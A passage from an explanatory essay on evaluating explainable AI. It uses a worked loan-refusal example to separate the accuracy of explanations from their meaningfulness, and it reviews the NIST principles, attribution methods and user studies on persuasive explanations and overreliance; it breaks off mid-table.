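Omissions can still mislead. Phillips and colleagues quote a definition by Weller, who calls explanations faithful if they convey a true understanding "without hiding important details". He compares this with the courtroom promise to tell the whole truth. An omission matters if the missing detail would change what the reader believes about the decision. If the lender tells Ana only that a favoured postcode would have won her the loan, it leaves out the 1 point for account history, but that point could not have changed the result. If it tells her only that a long account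 history would have raised her score, this is true, but she will probably conclude, wrongly, that it could have won her the loan.

### Four explanations of Ana's refusal

An explanation of Ana's refusal can be accurate, meaningful, both or neither. The formulas below give the features in the order income, account history, postcode, where 1 means the applicant has that advantage and 0 means she lacks it.

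| | Ana understands it | Ana doesn't understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | "You needed 5 points and scored 2, for your steady income. A favoured postcode would have added 4 points, and a long account history only 1." | f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃; x = (1, 0, 0); f(x) = 2 < 5 |
| **Inaccurate** | "We refused your application because your account history is too short." | φ = (0, −4, −1), relative to x = (1, 1, 1) |

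The formula in the top right gives the same information as the letter beside it. The attribution in the bottom right compares Ana with an applicant who has all three advantages, but its last two numbers are swapped. It should be (0, −1, −4).

If the reader is the lender's engineer instead of Ana, both formulas move to the left-hand column, because the engineer can read them. Their accuracy doesn't change, and the engineer will wrongly conclude from the second formula that account history lost Ana the most points.

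If the lender swaps the points for account history and postcode, the false letter becomes true. Both explanations in the bottom row are then accurate and both in the top row are inaccurate, but Ana still understands the same two.

### Which measures belong to which principle

Phillips and colleagues review the available measures, grouped by the principle each evaluates. For meaningfulness, they list simulation, performance on other tasks, ratings, and the size or complexity of the explanation or model.

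These measures vary across their examples. In simulation studies, Lage and colleagues recorded how accurately people reproduced a model's output, how long they took and how difficult they found it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict a model's estimate of a house price and to give their own estimate. Kim and colleagues showed people only the ingredients of typical recipes and measured how well they could classify them. Anderson and colleagues explained the actions of a trained software agent to people with no background in AI. They compared saliency maps, bar charts that broke down the agent's expected rewards, both together, and neither. People were most accurate with both.

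Phillips and colleagues list accuracy tests that measure fidelity and others that change the input or the model, such as deletion, removal with retraining, infidelity and parameter randomisation. They also mention having people check explanations for obvious errors.

The measures of meaningfulness therefore include both performance-focused and explanation-focused measures, while almost all the measures of accuracy are explanation-focused. Some of these classifications are debatable.

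Simulation scores depend on an explanation's accuracy as well as on whether people understand it, as Pinto and Paquette pointed out. Suppose 100 applicants with the same file as Ana read the false letter, and the lender asks which single change would have led to approval. If 90 answer "a longer account history" and 10 answer "a favoured postcode", the simulation score is 10%, even though the 90 understood the letter.

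Phillips and colleagues use a different test when they discuss explanations by people. An explanation is meaningful if its audience reaches the conclusion the explainer intended and members of the audience agree with each other about what that conclusion is. By this standard the false letter scores 90%. This test measures understanding without measuring accuracy, so it fits the definition of the Meaningful principle better than simulation does.

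Size is a poor measure of meaningfulness for a different reason. It can't take the reader into account. The accurate letter to Ana and the accurate formula use the same three features, and the formula is much shorter, but Ana understands only the letter. Counting features or symbols could still help a designer compare two letters in plain English.

Under accuracy, Phillips and colleagues include Wachter and colleagues' measure of how far a counterfactual is from the original input. For Ana, "a favoured postcode" and "a favoured postcode and a long account history" are both true counterfactuals, with scores of 6 and 7. The first is closer because it changes only one feature, which makes it more economical but no more accurate.

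Lenders wanted more specific advice. Burt and Hall (2020), in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, wrote on behalf of bnh.ai, a firm with legal and technical expertise in AI. They reported that organisations feared spending years and millions of dollars on an explanation method, only to learn that it was inaccurate or that regulators wouldn't accept it. They had three suggestions for testing accuracy:

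- Create artificial data in which the real drivers of the model's outputs are known, and check whether the method finds them.
- Compare the explanations with those from an older, more transparent model.
- Check whether explanations stay stable when the data or the model changes slightly.

The artificial data would provide the best evidence, because the tester knows the right answer. Agreement with an older model is harder to interpret, because the new model may make its decisions differently, in which case a correct explanation of it should disagree.

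The final report covers many accuracy tests, including one from a paper that Burt and Hall had recommended. But it doesn't specify which test a lender should use or what score would be good enough. Phillips had acknowledged this when NIST announced the draft, saying, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

### How well people explain their own decisions

Phillips and colleagues also ask whether people meet the four principles when they explain their own decisions. They conclude that people often fail to meet the accuracy principle, because the reasons people give don't reliably match the mental processes behind their choices.

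Psychologists call one cause of this the introspection illusion, the mistaken belief that people can find out their real reasons by looking inward. Evidence for it comes from experiments on choice blindness. Typically, people choose between two options, and researchers secretly switch the chosen one for the other before asking for reasons. Participants often fail to notice the switch and explain a choice they never made. Hall and colleagues have found this with jam and tea, and with answers to a survey on moral questions.

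Skilled judgments can be just as hard to explain. People can be very good at recognising faces but are inaccurate when they report which facial features they use. Phillips and colleagues cite research suggesting that mental processes become more automatic with expertise, and so harder to put into words. Having to explain a decision can even make it worse. People are usually poor at detecting lies when they have to say outright whether someone is lying, but can do better when researchers infer their judgment from a less direct task.

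People's explanations also have problems with meaningfulness. Phillips and colleagues cite a review by Jackson and colleagues, who found that most of the ways forensic scientists explain evidence to juries are misleading or easy to misunderstand. People do somewhat better at recognizing their knowledge limits. They tend to misjudge their ability compared with others, but their confidence in a particular answer predicts better than chance whether it is right.

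Some of the evidence on accuracy is weaker than the rest. Phillips and colleagues mention that brain activity related to a decision can appear up to 10 seconds before the person is aware of deciding. This suggests that the decision starts unconsciously, but it doesn't show that the reason the person later gives is false. Much of the other evidence concerns tastes, opinions and quick perceptual judgments. By contrast, a credit officer who adds up points on a form could explain a refusal quite accurately, because the form records the reasons.

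In their comments, Hadjimichael called this comparison interesting but long and asked what it contributed to principles for AI, while Burt and Hall found it valuable but somewhat detached from the goals of explainable AI. In the final report, Phillips and colleagues say that people disagree about whether machines should meet a higher standard than humans, and argue that a human baseline is useful either way.

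The baseline shows that a competent, sincere person can give a false explanation without knowing it, so sounding sincere and being right about the outcome are weak evidence of accuracy. It is less useful as a target, because explanations of software are easier to check and there is little reason to accept the same error rate for them. The lender can rerun its model on Ana's file as often as it likes with only the postcode changed, but it can't repeat that test on a credit officer, who would remember her.

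### Earlier pairs of criteria

Other researchers had already distinguished how accurately an explanation describes a model from how much it helps a reader, but they drew the distinction in different ways.

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, distinguish interpretability, which is describing a system in a way people can understand, from completeness, which is describing its operation accurately. An explanation is more complete if people can use it to anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Ana's counterfactual is accurate but not very complete, because she couldn't use it to predict the result for most other applicants. Phillips and colleagues note that Gilpin and colleagues allow for a trade-off between interpretability and completeness, as long as it doesn't obscure the system's key limitations.

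Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, Methods, and Applications in Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the terms descriptive accuracy and relevancy. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. They distinguish it from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model performs, much as Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they are working on. Relevancy therefore requires more than being understandable. If the lender told Ana that its model uses three features, the statement would be accurate and she would understand it, but it wouldn't help her find out why the model refused her.

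Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish whether an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning (faithfulness) from whether it convinces people (plausibility). Faithfulness is close to explanation accuracy, but plausibility isn't the same as meaningfulness. Ana may understand that she lost the loan because of her postcode and still find it hard to believe that a lender would use such a rule.

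In each of these pairs, the quality that depends on the reader is harder to define. Kim, Maathuis and Sent's *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Applications* (2024) reviewed 73 papers that tested explanations with users and identified 30 components of a meaningful explanation. It divided these components into the quality of the explanation in its context, its contribution to people's interaction with the AI, and its contribution to performance. "Meaningful" in this sense covers much more than understanding, so two studies that claim to measure meaningfulness can measure almost entirely different things.

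### What commenters wanted from the Meaningful principle

Several commenters also thought the draft's definition of "meaningful" was too vague or too weak. Hadjimichael proposed that an explanation is meaningful if and only if it allows an intended user with enough background to decide whether to trust the system. Kwan (2020), of San José State University, wanted users to understand the explanation in the context of the decision or task they would apply it to, which is close to Phillips and Przybocki's original principle.

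Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), of the AI company Truera, went furthest, arguing that an explanation should be thorough enough to justify the model's prediction and to let people reach the model's decision on their own. The score sheet would meet this standard, but Ana's counterfactual would not.

Each proposal would make the principle more useful to someone designing an explanation, but at least the last would also make accuracy part of meaningfulness, since nobody can reliably reproduce a model's decisions from a false account of it. Hadjimichael's has a related problem, because the false letter might allow Ana to decide that the lender's model is trustworthy, and whether that counts as success depends on whether she is right. The final report requires only that the intended reader underst​ands the explanation, which it says depends on the reader's knowledge and purpose. That leaves more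 work for the test's designer, but the false letter can still count as understood.

Other comments concerned the principles as a set. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce broadly supported all four. Roth (2020), of the University of Maryland, asked for a fifth, verifiability, which would measure how far people can establish, before a system runs, that its behaviour will stay within certain limits. He was thinking of robots and self-driving vehicles, which act before anyone can read an explanation. NIST didn't add this principle, but it did include actions in its final definition of an output, as he had also suggested. In *NIST Draft on Explainability*, Hoffman (2020) dismissed each of the four principles as "a myth" and criticised the draft for relying on weak distinctions. The final report nevertheless lists his and his colleagues' satisfaction scale as a measure of meaningfulness.

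### Later use at NIST

When NIST published the draft, it planned to develop methods for measuring the principles and eventually a "metrologist's guide" to AI systems (metrology is the science of measurement), according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NIST News*. NIST's best-known later document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is much broader and includes explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), a review of policy documents in the EU, US and UK, finds that the framework gives explainability a narrower role than NIST's earlier work did, because it connects explainability only with evaluating trustworthiness.

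The framework refers readers to the four principles but uses two different terms. Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns what its output means in the context of its intended purpose. Broniatowski, one of Phillips's co-authors, had argued in a separate 2021 NIST report that these are distinct requirements.

The distinction between explainability and interpretability divides explanations by subject, not by quality. Explainability would cover how the lender's model adds up points, and interpretability would cover what a score of 2 means for Ana's application. Either kind of explanation could be true or false, and Ana might or might not understand it.

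## What separating accuracy from meaningfulness adds

Researchers evaluating an explanation have to decide which property to judge and how to measure it. Accuracy and meaningfulness are properties, while performance-focused and explanation-focused evaluation are methods of measuring them. Researchers can use either method to measure either property.

### Four combinations

It is easy to assume that formal tests measure accuracy and studies with people measure meaningfulness. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes a similar division between faithfulness and plausibility, which it defines as how well an explanation fits the user's understanding of the model. According to the paper, user studies can assess plausibility but not faithfulness. But people can help to test accuracy too, and each of the four combinations has its own measure:

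| | Performance-focused | Explanation-focused |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Readers who understand the explanation predict the model's output | Researchers compare the explanation with the score sheet |
| **Meaningfulness** | Readers work out what the explanation implies for a new applicant, whatever the model would do | Readers rate how clear the explanation is |

The letter that gives Ana's short account history as the reason fails both accuracy tests but would probably pass both meaningfulness tests, because most readers can tell what it implies and would call it clear.

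Predictions measure accuracy only if participants understand the explanation, since otherwise their mistakes could come from confusion. Researchers could train a program to make the predictions instead, but a program can predict correctly from a false explanation. Suppose an attribution method always swaps the numbers for account history and postcode. The program could still predict every decision, because the swapped numbers add up to the right score. A person who read them would be misled about what matters to the lender.

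Most common measures mix several properties. A simulation score depends on both accuracy and understanding, and a decision score also depends on how often the AI is right and what people already know. Pinto and Paquette think that studies of realistic tasks can measure how well people understand an explanation but don't directly address whether it is faithful. They also think that tests without people can support few claims about either property. This seems too pessimistic about accuracy, because comparing an attribution with the score sheet requires no participants and tests accuracy more directly than a simulation does.

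Pinto and Paquette also argue that people can't understand an explanation unless it is plausible. This is doubtful, even on their own account. They point out that a faithful but implausible explanation can reveal a fault in the model, such as having learned from noise in its training data, but someone has to understand the explanation to notice the fault.

### One score, two possible faults

A simple calculation shows why a mixed score is hard to interpret. Suppose participants predict whether the lender's model approved or refused each applicant, and half of the right answers are approvals. Participants who understand the explanation predict correctly at a rate *a*, which stands for the explanation's accuracy. The others guess and are right half the time. If a share *c* of participants understand the explanation, the average score is

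S = c·a + (1 − c)·0.5

Two very different explanations can both score 70%:

| | *a* | *c* | Score | Score if everyone understood it | Score if it were fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but partly wrong | 0.7 | 1 | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Correct but hard to follow | 1 | 0.4 | 70% | 100% | 70% |

The lender can't tell from the score of 70% whether to replace the method that produced an explanation or reword the explanation. It should replace the method behind the first explanation, because plainer English would not improve it. It should rewrite the second in plainer English, because a better method could not make it more accurate.

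Rearranging the formula gives S − 0.5 = c(a − 0.5), so the gain over guessing is the share who understand the explanation multiplied by its advantage over guessing. If *a* is below 0.5, making the explanation clearer makes predictions worse. For example, an explanation with *a* = 0.2 scores 35% if half the participants understand it and 20% if they all do.

This is why a clear, convincing explanation can do more harm than a confusing one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" here. The judge would have no reason to doubt it, but might question an explanation they couldn't understand.

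Researchers can find out which fault an explanation has by measuring *c* separately with a quiz on what the explanation implies. They can then calculate a = 0.5 + (S − 0.5)/c. If the score *S* is 70% and 40% of participants understand the explanation, *a* is 1. If all of them understand it, *a* is 0.7. Researchers can instead look only at the predictions of people who pass the quiz, although these people might also be better at predicting the model without an explanation.

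The estimate of *a* can be imprecise when few people understand the explanation. A score of 70% from 100 independent predictions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Dividing by a *c* of 0.4 raises the standard error of *a* to about 11 points, even if researchers know *c* exactly.

The 50% score for guessing is also an assumption. If people who don't understand an explanation can score 75% by always answering "refuse", the correct but difficult explanation would score 85%. The clear but partly wrong one would still score 70%, less than the 75% people could score with no explanation.

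### A false reason that predicts every decision

In this calculation, *a* measures only how often predictions from the explanation are right. An explanation can produce perfect predictions and still be false, just as a surrogate can match every real decision while using the wrong criteria.

Suppose a long account history and a favoured postcode always occur together among the lender's applicants. Applicants who have neither get a score of 0 or 2, depending on their income, and those who have both get 5 or 7. The rule "approve anyone with a long account history" therefore predicts every decision correctly. But if the lender tells Ben that it approved him because of his long history, that explanation is false, because he would have passed without the history but not without the postcode. For approved applicants without a steady income, the history is half the reason, because they need both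 advantages to reach 5.

Forward simulation can't reveal the error if it uses only real applicants, because participants who follow the false rule get every answer right. It becomes visible once the two features come apart. If the lender expands into new areas, it may receive applications from people who have only one of the two:

| Steady income | Long history | Favoured postcode | Score | Model's decision | Prediction from the false rule |
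|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | 1 | Refuse | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 | Refuse | Approve |
| No | No | Yes | 4 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | 6 | Approve | Approve only with a long history, so refuse |

The rule was right about every earlier applicant, but it is wrong about three of these four kinds.

The features can also stop occurring together because someone acts on the explanation. If Ana believes she needs a longer account history, she may wait for years and apply again. She will then have 3 points and the model will refuse her again, so following the false explanation will have made her an applicant for whom that explanation fails.

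Feature attributions have a similar problem with correlated features. To measure a feature's contribution, the game-theoretic method behind SHAP leaves out some features and averages the model's score over possible values for them. The marginal version takes these values from all applicants, which can create combinations that never occur. The conditional version uses only applicants who match the applicant being explained on the remaining features.

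Suppose that half of the lender's applicants have a steady income and, independently, half have both a long history and a favoured postcode. The average score is then 3.5, so the attribution has to divide up the 3.5 points by which Ben's score of 7 exceeds it:

| | Income | Account history | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The marginal version shows that the postcode counts four times as much as account history, as it does on the score sheet. The conditional version gives them equal credit, because either one can be inferred from the other. It would give them equal credit even if the lender removed account history from the score sheet.

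*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this drawback of the conditional version with two correlated features, one of which has no effect on the model. The marginal version, however, requires the model's output for inputs unlike its training data, where the model may behave oddly. The paper recommends the marginal version for explaining a model and the conditional version for exploring relationships in the data.

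*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes the same distinction with two examples. Marginal attributions were more effective for applicants who wanted to change a model's prediction. Conditional attributions identified more of the true features for researchers looking for causes in biological data, at least when the model used few features. The better choice therefore depends on the purpose. Ana wants to know why the model refused her, so the lender should use marginal attributions.

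Phillips and colleagues also note that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still be inaccurate, and that developers can use misleading explanations to hide a model's unfairness.

### Persuasive explanations

An explanation with no useful information can still raise people's scores in a decision task if it persuades them to follow the AI more often and the AI is right often enough. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes persuasiveness as making the model's prediction convincing, regardless of whether the prediction is right or the explanation is faithful.

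Suppose credit officers review 100 decisions by a model that is right about 80 of them. Without an explanation, they follow 70% of its right decisions and 50% of its wrong ones, so they decide 56 + 10 = 66 cases correctly. With an explanation, both rates rise by 20 percentage points. The officers then decide 72 + 6 = 78 cases correctly, but they also follow 14 wrong decisions instead of 10. If the model were right about only 40 cases, the same explanation would reduce the number they decide correctly from 58 to 54.

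In general, if a share *p* of the AI's outputs are right, and the explanation raises acceptance by *r* for right outputs and by *w* for wrong ones, the share of right decisions changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·w

If *r* and *w* are equal, the explanation raises the score whenever the AI is right more than half the time, whether or not the explanation is true. To show that an explanation helps people recognise the AI's mistakes, researchers have to report separately how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

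*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) studied this problem with a question-answering task. Each of 136 participants read eight short passages, each with a question and an answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Four answers were right and four were wrong, but participants didn't know this. Most participants also saw one of seven kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words or a short text, which always supported the answer. Two control groups saw none.

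Participants correctly judged 515 of 544 right answers (95%) but only 283 of 544 wrong ones (52%). They often accepted wrong answers, but these totals include the control groups, so they don't show that explanations were the cause. Among participants who saw explanations, those who did better tended to trust the AI less (a correlation of −0.38) and to find the explanations less helpful (−0.26) and less satisfying (−0.25).

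Pafla and colleagues call this the "dilemma of AI errors", because an explanation that people find helpful may lead them to accept a wrong answer. The danger is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it because the AI was right only half the time. With such an AI, a participant who accepts every answer would score 50%, while one who accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones would score 75%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the first participant would score 95% and the second 88.5%, so the correlation between trust and performance could be positive.

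The comparisons between kinds of explanation don't settle the question either. Participants did best with highlights from Integrated Gradients, judging 81% of answers correctly, although they rated these highlights less helpful than ones made by people. But participants without explanations scored 79% on the same questions, and none of the differences in performance were significant. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect the modest effects that explanations usually have.

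The study also shows that an explanation can have little to do with the model it supposedly explains. The language model BERT produced the machine answers, but ChatGPT wrote some of the explanations for them. The human explanations came from other participants, who had provided them for their own answers. The researchers presented those answers as the AI's. The ChatGPT and human explanations could support an answer, but they did not describe how BERT had found it. Their results therefore show how persuasive and useful they were, not how accurately they explained the model.

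Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, directly varied how persuasive the explanations were. They recruited 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. For each task, three of the four groups also saw the model's explanation, which the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

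Marusich and colleagues expected persuasive explanations to make people's decisions less accurate, but found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups (p = 0.44). People did follow the AI more often when they saw explanations, but the increase was significant only for neutral explanations (p = 0.03). It was smaller for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because participants found their exaggerated language unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones.

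These results are compatible. GPT-4o was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and style. If an explanation made people follow 5 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong predictions from an AI that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which would be hard to detect with 80 people per style. If acceptance of wrong predictions rose by more than 5 points, the gain would shrink or disappear.

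Explanations can also help people recognise mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested people on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI was right about 60% of them. They measured how often participants agreed with right answers and how often they recovered from wrong ones by finding the correct answer themselves:

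| Task and support | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, with written explanations | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, with the AI's probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT, with written explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the visual puzzles, the differences between kinds of support were not significant, though the difference in recovery came close (p = 0.055). In a separate study with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer to a puzzle raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made participants more confident but no more accurate.

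On the LSAT, explanations written by a language model improved both agreement and recovery, so accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Persuasion alone can't explain this, because it would have made people recover from fewer wrong answers. The explanations likely helped because readers could check each step of the argument against the question, which is much harder with a visual pattern. But each group had only 20 people, and those who saw the explanations still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. The paper also gives the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of them may be a reporting error.

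*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes two main approaches to reducing overreliance. Designers can encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, or show them how certain the model is. The LSAT explanations may have worked partly in the first way, by giving people reasoning to check. The probabilities for the visual puzzles are an example of the second approach.

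### Objections to accuracy as a separate criterion

Explanations could arguably be judged by usefulness alone. Guo and colleagues argue that explanations are a means to an end, and Hullman adds in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that a guarantee of faithfulness may or may not help people use an explanation. The LSAT result supports this view. Participants needed a sound argument about the question, and it made no difference whether the argument described how the model had chosen its answer.

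This objection holds when people only want to know the right answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly treats the choice between the two properties as depending on the use. But many uses require people to draw conclusions about the model itself, as when Ana decides what to change before applying again or an auditor looks for discrimination. An explanation has to be accurate to be useful for these purposes, and a test on existing applicants may not reveal that it is false.

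Readers of Hullman's post described uses for explanations beyond improving decisions. One argued that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis might reasonably refuse help from an AI whose reasoning she can't review, even if it is more accurate than the average expert. Another imagined a loan officer who overrules a model's refusal because the explanation shows that the model penalized the applicant for having lower job security as a trans person. In both examples the explanation has to be true. A false one would make the radiologist think she had checked the AI's reasoning when she hadn't, and would lead the loan officer to overrule the wrong refusals.

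Wachter and colleagues' defence of counterfactuals raises a different objection, because a counterfactual can help Ana without describing the process. The counterfactual must still be true of the model, and correlated features make this harder to judge. Suppose again that everyone with a long history also has a favoured postcode, and the lender tells Ana, "If you had a long account history, we would have approved you." This is false if the rest of her file stays the same. But the lender could reply that it has approved every applicant with a long history, so if Ana had one, she would have the postcode too. To rule out this reading, the letter should say what stays the same, for example that a longer history would not be enough at her current address.

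"The reason" for a decision is also hard to identify because it depends on the level of detail. The model refused Ana because she scored below 5, because she had no favoured postcode, and because the lender chose to give postcodes 4 points. All three are true, so a tester has to decide which question the explanation should answer before judging its accuracy. Some answers are still wrong, since Ana's short account history is not the reason at any of these levels.

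Pinto and Paquette report that researchers disagree about how accurate an explanation needs to be. Some think an approximate explanation can give people enough understanding for a particular task, while others warn that it can mislead them. Pinto and Paquette themselves want a high level of faithfulness but don't think every situation requires perfection.

The rule "we approve anyone with a favoured postcode" is wrong only about applicants with no other advantage, so whether a reader can rely on it depends on their situation. Ana could rely on it completely, because with her steady income, moving would bring her to 6 points. But it would mislead someone with no advantages, who would still be a point short after moving.

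Finally, meaningfulness depends on the audience, so it arguably isn't a property of the explanation at all, but this dependence is a reason to measure it separately. Suppose the lender gives a fully accurate formula to its engineers and to a group of applicants, and all of the engineers but only 40% of the applicants understand it. With the same guessing rate as before, the engineers would score 100% in a simulation and the applicants 70%. The explanation is equally accurate for both groups, so the difference in scores comes only from the share who understand it.

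Researchers may also disagree about which property matters more because they have different audiences in mind. Pinto and Paquette suggest that technical researchers emphasise faithfulness because they think of engineers, while researchers in human-computer interaction emphasise intelligibility because they think of users outside research. Phillips and colleagues note that what the same people find meaningful shifts as they gain experience with a system. A lender that tests an explanation on newly hired credit officers may therefore need to test their understanding again a year later, but it has to repeat the accuracy test only if it changes the model or the explanation.

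## Experiments on whether the measures agree

Formal tests and ratings require far fewer resources than experiments in which people carry out a task, so it would be convenient if all three agreed, but researchers rarely check whether they do. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), only 128 of 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability (0.7%) tested their explanations on people. The true share may be higher, because the search for such tests covered only papers whose keywords also referred to human explainability. A few studies have applied two or more kinds of measure to the same explanations.

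### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

Buçinca and colleagues ran two online experiments with the same 24 photos of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients, and it was correct for 75% of the meals. It explained half of its judgments with examples (four photos of meals it classed as similar) and the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

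In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made the judgment themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| People who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
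| **Making the decision** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| People who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted what the AI would decide preferred the examples, while people who made decisions themselves preferred the ingredient lists. Trust reversed in the same way. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results from prediction tasks may not carry over to decisions. They repeated both experiments with the same main results, so the reversal in preferences is fairly secure. The evidence about performance is weaker, because neither task showed a significant overall difference between the two kinds of explanation. However, examples helped people catch the AI's mistakes in the decision task (p = 0.01), an effect that the prediction task did not show.

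The decision task also lets us compare ratings with performance. Most people preferred and trusted the AI that showed ingredient lists, although they accepted more of its wrong recommendations. Their preference did little harm overall, because people did slightly better with the lists in the three quarters of cases where the AI was right. The preference would matter more to someone choosing an explanation to reduce overreliance.

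People made the correct decision 46% of the time without the AI and 68% with the AI but no explanations. Explanations of either kind raised this to 74%. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%, so the gain from explanations could come at least partly from persuading people to accept the AI's recommendations.

Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences reversed because the two tasks require different amounts of effort. People who have to predict the AI's decision must study its explanations, so they prefer the ones that are easier to use. People who are making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a follow-up, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention, and 8 of them preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. This fits the theory, but a sample of 11 people, mostly graduate students,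 isn't enough to establish it.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of saliency maps, cites this work as a reason to judge explanations by objective performance, because the method that does better on one measure can do worse on another.

### Saliency maps on photographs

Most of the other comparisons concern saliency maps and compare formal scores with human performance. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, asked 62 people whether a face looked happy or angry. The participants saw only the pixels that a saliency method had ranked highest, starting with 5% of the picture and ending with 60%. An emotion-recognition network classified the same partial pictures, which gave each method an automatic score. People consistently did best with pixels chosen by guided backpropagation, which traces the output back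 through the network and keeps only positive contributions. They did worst with the plain gradient. The automatic scores gave no stable ranking of the methods, and the gradient sometimes came first.

The human ranking may be a poor measure of explanation, though, because participants had to recognise a face and were not asked about the network. Guided backpropagation mostly picks out edges, and an outline shows a smile well. Some of the instability in the automatic scores may also be noise, because the experiment used only ten photos and the network gives one output per picture. The human results are smoother because they are averaged over 62 people.

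Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, found more agreement with a similar design. People and a network classified photos from fragments, some of which came from the saliency methods Grad-CAM and XRAI. Grad-CAM's fragments worked well for both on indoor scenes and landscapes but not on objects, and the reverse was true of XRAI's. Their results differed on fragments that other people had selected, by hand or through their eye movements. Automatic and human results can therefore agree, at least when the human task is recognition.

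Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether a network had labelled a photo correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw a heatmap or three similar photos from the training data. One type of heatmap came from separate software that highlights the most prominent object in a photo without using the network.

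| Support | Correct answers, general photos | Correct answers, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On general photos, the three heatmaps did not differ significantly, so a map with no information about the network was about as good as maps that had some. On dog breeds, people shown the Extremal Perturbation heatmap or the similar photos did significantly worse than people shown confidence alone. No group did well on dog breeds. Two thirds of the test photos had wrong labels, so a participant who saw a typical mix and rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

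Nguyen and colleagues also scored the heatmaps with the pointing game and two other measures of overlap with boxes that people had drawn. These scores correlated poorly with human performance. The weak correlation is a good reason not to use box overlap in place of a user study, but box overlap doesn't test whether an explanation is accurate.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did test an accuracy measure, with forward simulation and a much larger sample. They collected data from 1,150 people and, after screening, analysed the data from about 720 of them. Each participant worked on one of three tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves mostly by the background; in the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart; and in the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

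In each of three rounds, participants studied five photos with the network's output and, in most groups, a saliency map. They then predicted the output for seven new photos without maps. Colin and colleagues divided each group's share of correct predictions by that of a group that had trained without maps, so a score of 1.34 means 34% more correct predictions.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
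|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

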